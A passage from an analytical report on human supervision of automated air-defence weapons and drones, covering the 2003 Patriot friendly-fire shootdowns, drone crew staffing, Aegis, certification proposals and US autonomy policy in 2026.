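However, the operator learns from experience that the computer was right in about 17 of every 18 vetoes. Trusting it more is a sensible response, but it makes justified vetoes rarer along with needless ones. A more accurate computer would give the operator even more reason to trust it. If it made one error per 10,000 classifications instead of 10, only about one veto in 170 would be justified. In this example, the Army would be asking for enough expertise that half the operator's vetoes of the original computer were justified, which would require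 rejecting no more than about one correct classification in 1,700.

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were wrong, so vetoing a decision to fire would have been justified far more often than a veto in the example. The danger is that crews learn to trust the computer from thousands of routine classifications and then extend that trust to the few tracks it selects as targets, where it is much less reliable.

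### What a capable crew costs

According to *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, operators of a system like the Patriot need several years of full-time work just to reach journeyman level, where they are competent but not yet expert. They have to learn much of the job by doing it. But the Army moved soldiers to other posts fairly quickly, so units generally formed their crews from their newest and least experienced people. To keep experts at the console, the Army would have to change how it manages careers, which a weapon's price doesn't include. An army that has lost its experts may also need a long time to replace them.

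The Air Force had a similar problem with the Reaper drone. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Air Force still based its number of instructor posts on a 49-day course from 2009, although the course had grown to 83 days. It had not filled even those posts, so officials temporarily shortened the training. Training is easy to cut when instructors are scarce, and the effects may not show until a crew meets a situation it never practised.

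Testing and redesign cost money too. Hawley tells buyers to expect a period of debugging in which units in the field find out what a new system can do. In tests of upgraded Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 kept appearing, especially when events didn't follow the script. The spending may continue for decades. Roff-Perkins, a political scientist, notes that the US Navy was still paying to develop its Aegis weapon system more than 40 years after starting it in 1968. She also argues that nobody can really trace the full cost of an autonomous weapon, because its parts come from many companies and laboratories that may not publish what they spend. Both points are fair, but crewed ships and aircraft also need upgrades for decades. Aegis shows that advanced weapons are expensive to keep current, but it is weak evidence of how much autonomy adds to the cost.

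### The people behind an "unmanned" aircraft

The Reaper is the best-documented case of a machine that was supposed to need fewer people. Cullen opens his thesis on the Reaper by remarking that few people know what drone operators do. Official figures indicate roughly how many people it takes to keep one in the air.

The military counts drone operations in patrols, or "combat lines", each of which keeps one aircraft over a target area around the clock. A typical patrol by Reapers or their smaller predecessor, the Predator, uses four aircraft and 108 people, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Of these, 49 work at the control station, usually in the United States, and 59 at a base nearer the fighting, where they launch, land and repair the aircraft. Ten pilots and ten sensor operators take turns at the control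 station, and three more of each handle take-offs and landings. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

Other counts are higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people per Predator or Reaper patrol, and about 260 for the larger Global Hawk, including about 160 who analyse its images. The U.S. Air Force's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* gives nearly 200 per patrol and calls it a myth that these aircraft need less manpower. The counts differ at least partly because they include different groups of people. CSIS leaves out the analysts because a crewed aircraft with the same cameras, flying the same hours, would produce just as many images to study. That makes 108 a better figure than 200 for a comparison with crewed aircraft.

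The Reaper isn't autonomous, since a pilot flies it by remote control, so none of these figures shows that autonomy needs more people. CSIS argues that its crews are large partly because the Air Force has automated too little. The Army's version of the Predator takes off and lands by itself, and fully adopting such a system could let the Air Force do without the six pilots and sensor operators at the forward base. Simpler controls could let one person do both jobs at the control station, and one person could supervise several aircraft. This is evidence against Hoffman and Hawley if they mean that automation never reduces crews.

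Such savings are limited, though, because pilots and sensor operators make up 26 of the 108, or about a quarter. Even if a future Reaper flew and aimed itself, the Air Force would still need maintainers, other ground staff, and people to supervise the aircraft.

### Where the savings went

The Reaper does save labour in one sense. CSIS found that a Reaper's personnel cost about as much as an F-22 fighter's, but the Reaper spends far more time in the air. At its peak, each Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800. Its personnel cost per flying hour was therefore considerably lower.

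The Air Force's workforce did not shrink. Commanders asked for more surveillance, and by 2017 the Predators and Reapers were flying 385,000 hours a year, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft together. The crewed aircraft kept flying too. The old U-2 spy plane held steady at 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year, while the Global Hawk, a drone that does a similar job, passed 32,000. GAO reported that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots rose by 76% from 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots stayed about the same.

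David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the "law of stretched systems". An organisation runs at the limit of its capacity, so it uses any improvement to do more work at a faster pace rather than to reduce the workload. Drone crews felt this effect as constant pressure that, according to CSIS, left little time for training or leave. Because they fought from their home bases, they also had no return from deployment to give them a break. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of alternating periods of combat and training, but it did not plan to carry it out fully until 2024. By September 2019, 20% of its drone pilot posts and 28% of its sensor operator posts were empty.

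"Law" is too strong a word for this pattern, because CSIS attributes the growth in human work to a large unmet demand for surveillance and expects that other missions, with less demand in peacetime, could yield real savings. It is also odd to count all of the extra work as a drawback of automation, since commanders got several times as much surveillance as before and presumably wanted it. But they did not get the smaller payroll that the technology's supporters had led them to expect.

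A lower cost per flying hour can also leave out other costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the Global Hawk drone with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft. The Global Hawk's recurring costs per flying hour were 38% lower. That advantage shrank to 17% when the analysts included the purchase price, because they expected each Global Hawk to have a shorter life. Unmanned aircraft were also destroyed at a considerably higher rate than crewed ones.

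### Different work, more skilled work or more people?

Hoffman and Hawley's general claim combines three separate claims, and some have better evidence than others. The claim that automation changes the work is well supported. The Patriot operator became a monitor, and the Reaper's crew spread out over two continents and took on new tasks.

The claim that the work needs more skill holds for some jobs. A Patriot operator who has to catch the computer's rare errors needs to understand the computer as well as the air battle. The evidence from the Reaper is mixed. Its training course grew longer, but by some estimates that CSIS cites, training a drone pilot costs 95% less than training a pilot for crewed aircraft. The Army lets enlisted soldiers fly its drones, while the Air Force has mostly insisted on officers, partly because of service tradition and partly because the Army flies simpler missions.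 Skill requirements seem to depend mainly on what is left for the person to do, since steering an aircraft with a mouse is easier than flying one from the cockpit, but overruling a computer in a few seconds is harder than following its advice.

The evidence does not support the claim that automation generally requires more people. Drones needed less labour for each hour of flight, but total labour grew because commanders wanted many more hours. Whether an army ends up needing fewer people therefore depends a good deal on how it uses the labour saved per hour. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield already has to stand watch around the clock, so commanders cannot ask it for six times as many hours, and savings should be easier to keep there than with drones. The Army did make some savings after 1991, when it cut the training and experience of the crews it was counting on to catch the computer's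 mistakes.

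## Can human oversight of such weapons be made to work?

Hawley tells armies to rely on expert crews, but he also writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". After 35 years with the Patriot, he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for the job. If nobody can do it reliably, the value of spending years preparing people for it is questionable.

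The answer probably depends on what "reliable" means. An expert crew can catch more of the computer's errors than a novice crew and still miss too many for a commander to rely on it. If so, expertise is worth developing, but it doesn't justify fielding a weapon with known faults and expecting the crew to make up for them, as the Army did before 2003.

### The dangerous middle ground

In 2017 Hawley expected air defences to stay for the foreseeable future in the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation, a phrase he borrowed from a book by Donald Norman. He classed shootdowns like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", meaning better crews could make them rarer but could not prevent them all.

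By then, US air and missile defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and Hawley thinks it had little effect. Developers and commanders assured him they met it, even where this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley says that an ill-trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one. An operator who can't question a classification will approve it, so the weapon fires at the same targets as it would with nobody there. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to authorise the shot, and they did. A rule that requires a person at the console would be satisfied by that crew and by one that would have waited.

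### What the Army changed after 2003

The most concrete remedy was a new Patriot setting called Weapon Safe. Like the standby procedure of 2003, it stops the computer from firing by itself. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal that with Weapon Safe, readying the launchers no longer sets off a shot, because operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement. This setting would probably have saved the F/A-18 if the tactical director in 2003 only meant to prepare, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down had consented to the engagement.

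Hawley's team was mildly surprised that design changes like this one created a need for more training. They worked with the Army's air defence school on a trial of "deliberate practice", a method of building expertise. Expert operators taught soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using new lessons and stand-alone training equipment. The team wanted to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it.

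Hawley reports positive results on all three counts but gives no figures, and his team had helped design the course it was judging. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how many more errors a better-trained crew would catch. Afterwards, units could acquire the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded from a later Patriot trial that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

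By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made courses much longer or introduced the longer postings that Hawley wanted.

The Pentagon is now reconsidering careers in this field, though for a different reason. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to open the command by October 2027, and that a memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the armed services on robotics career fields. A separate career field could keep experienced people in these jobs longer. However, the command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, which could just as easily leave it with few experts for the many machines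 it produces.

Hawley also proposes testing and costing the weapon together with its crew, in the organisation that will use it, because tests of the hardware alone give a biased picture of cost and performance. He admits that human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting how many, or when. So nobody can calculate in advance how much safer Weapon Safe or a longer course will make a battery, which is a good reason to measure it in trials with real crews.

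### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy has a similar weapon but has organised its crews differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on many Navy ships. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, but a person can halt the engagement.

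| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour human decisions |
| Crew's task | React quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and can do so by hand |
| Best-known error | In 2003, crews accepted wrong classifications | In 1988, a crew misread correct information |

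The 1988 error was far deadlier than those of 2003. The USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack. The Navy's approach gives people more room to correct the computer, but also to misinterpret its correct readings.

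The study shows that two organisations can use much the same technology in very different ways, but it can't show which way is safer, because it doesn't compare error rates and the two services operate in different surroundings. Its evidence of the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down. The manual warns that the IFF equipment may fail, but it also tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule would not have protected the Tornado's crew, who died because their aircraft's transponder was silent.

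In December 2024, a month after the study came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The Navy prefers human decisions, but this evidently does not prevent friendly fire either.

### Attacks too fast for consent

The most practical objection to requiring human consent is that a salvo of missiles leaves no time for it. Hawley accepts this and would let the machine fight such an attack.

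A person can still decide when a weapon operates automatically. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. Human judgment lies in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to switch modes.

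Permission to fire automatically makes sense for a gun that defends one ship for a few minutes. The Patriot shows how it can fail, since batteries in 2003 were in automatic mode while many friendly aircraft were overhead. The permission needs to end when the salvo does, and somebody has to be responsible for ending it, which is also easier than catching a single false track in a few seconds.

### Certify the weapon instead?

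Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy F/A-18 pilot, would have humans decide even earlier. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people under fire, short of time and overloaded with information, lack meaningful control. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

One of her examples is from 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A crew member on a radar plane watching the area had cleared the helicopters to enter, but this information did not reach the colleague who was talking to the fighters. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

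Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two stages. First, the weapon's makers and buyers must prove in rigorous tests that it can identify its intended targets significantly better than people in similar circumstances. Then a senior person must certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. She would also end US manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. She wanted to keep human control for moving or unexpected targets for the time being, because computer vision in 2019 was too unreliable.

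The main attraction of her proposal is that it doesn't ask a bored operator to do the impossible. It also fits the evidence that the Army could have prevented the Tornado's loss by tightening the Patriot's criteria before the war. But the Army kept the Patriot in service even though tests had shown that it misclassified targets. A certificate is useful only if somebody has the power to refuse it, and it holds only for conditions like those tested. Criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world might have passed a general test and still been wrong for Iraq.

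Cummings and Hawley both doubt that people can exercise control in the last few seconds. Their main difference is that she would certify the weapon, while he would test it with its crew. His approach is better for any weapon that still relies on an operator to catch its mistakes, because testing the machine alone leaves out the operator's part of the safeguard.

### Has air defence already emptied out human control?

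Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think diplomats have overlooked how decades of air defence have changed the idea of human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied shootdowns involving four of them. In their view, armies have automated one task after another, leaving operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They fear that states now treat this reduced role as normal, so a treaty requiring human control could end up approving it.

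Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley want international law to require meaningful human control. For each targeting decision, the operator would have to understand how the system selects targets (including its known weaknesses), understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision. The operator should also be able to abort an attack.

These conditions are more useful than the word "meaningful" because an inspector could check them. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of them, since it had neither a wider picture of the airspace nor the training to question the computer.

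The evidence for the broader claim is weaker, since Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases from among disasters. Such cases show that human control can be nominal, but not how often it is, because a crew that correctly holds its fire leaves no accident to investigate. The conditions are also hard to meet in defence against a salvo, because nobody can scrutinise each decision. States would have to exempt that case or count the whole salvo as one decision, and either choice would still allow the kind of automatic operation that caused trouble in 2003.

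### Does better AI remove the problem?

AI has advanced enormously since 2016, when one of its most celebrated achievements was beating a champion at the board game Go. By late 2026, AI models had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cummings's example of weak computer vision is no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do. In it, a program misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they lay at odd angles.

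An air defence system that can identify aircraft may still not be reliable enough, because it has to identify thousands of them in a row correctly. If such a system had misclassified one in a thousand of the 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, it would have made 41 mistakes.

Machine-learning systems may also fail differently from the Patriot of 2003. ARI, a US advocacy group, points out that Patriot and Aegis followed explicit rules, so engineers could trace an error afterwards. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples and can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions change. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in surveillance images, was trained on images from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until it was given local ones. An enemy may cause such failures, for example by slightly altering an object's appearance so that the software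 misidentifies it.

Still, a model that used more context than the Patriot's software might well have recognised the Tornado as a landing aircraft. As machines improve, the case for Cummings's approach gets stronger, because the operator has fewer errors to catch and less practice at catching them. An army could then leave the dangerous middle ground by relying on the machine. To know that the machine was reliable enough for this, the army would need tests large enough to detect very rare errors, in conditions close to those of the next war.

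### What the rules require in 2026

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says it does not contain the words "human in the loop" and bans no type of autonomous weapon. Even officials get this wrong. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive as support for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

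The directive uses "judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, which a commander can make well before a weapon finds its target. This is more honest than claiming that an operator can check everything. But a commander can only make an informed decision if someone passes on the test results, which the Army failed to do with the Patriot.

Some autonomous weapons must pass two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. According to Horowitz, systems that defend bases and ships are exempt because existing reviews are sufficient. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield seems to fall under this exemption, which is odd because the best-documented failures of supervision have occurred in air defence.

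On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for robust, controllable systems that preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A week later US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and asking how the new version would prevent it. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December.

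Congress may write part of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for a defence secretary to drop than a directive, but putting the phrase into law would not make it clearer.

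In April 2026 ARI proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to grasp even the basics of a situation and gain little after seven. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must respond without delay would be exempt.

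Five seconds would have made little difference in 2003. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the RAF board's estimate, and still fired. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was set up to fight ballistic missiles, so the exemption would probably cover it. ARI calls time necessary but insufficient. Its less striking proposal is more promising. Before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system, the supplier would have to document how the system is known to fail, which is information the Patriot crews lacked.

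An international rule seems further away. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. Talks in Geneva had produced no treaty by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that a growing number of states and campaign groups were calling for regulation or a ban.
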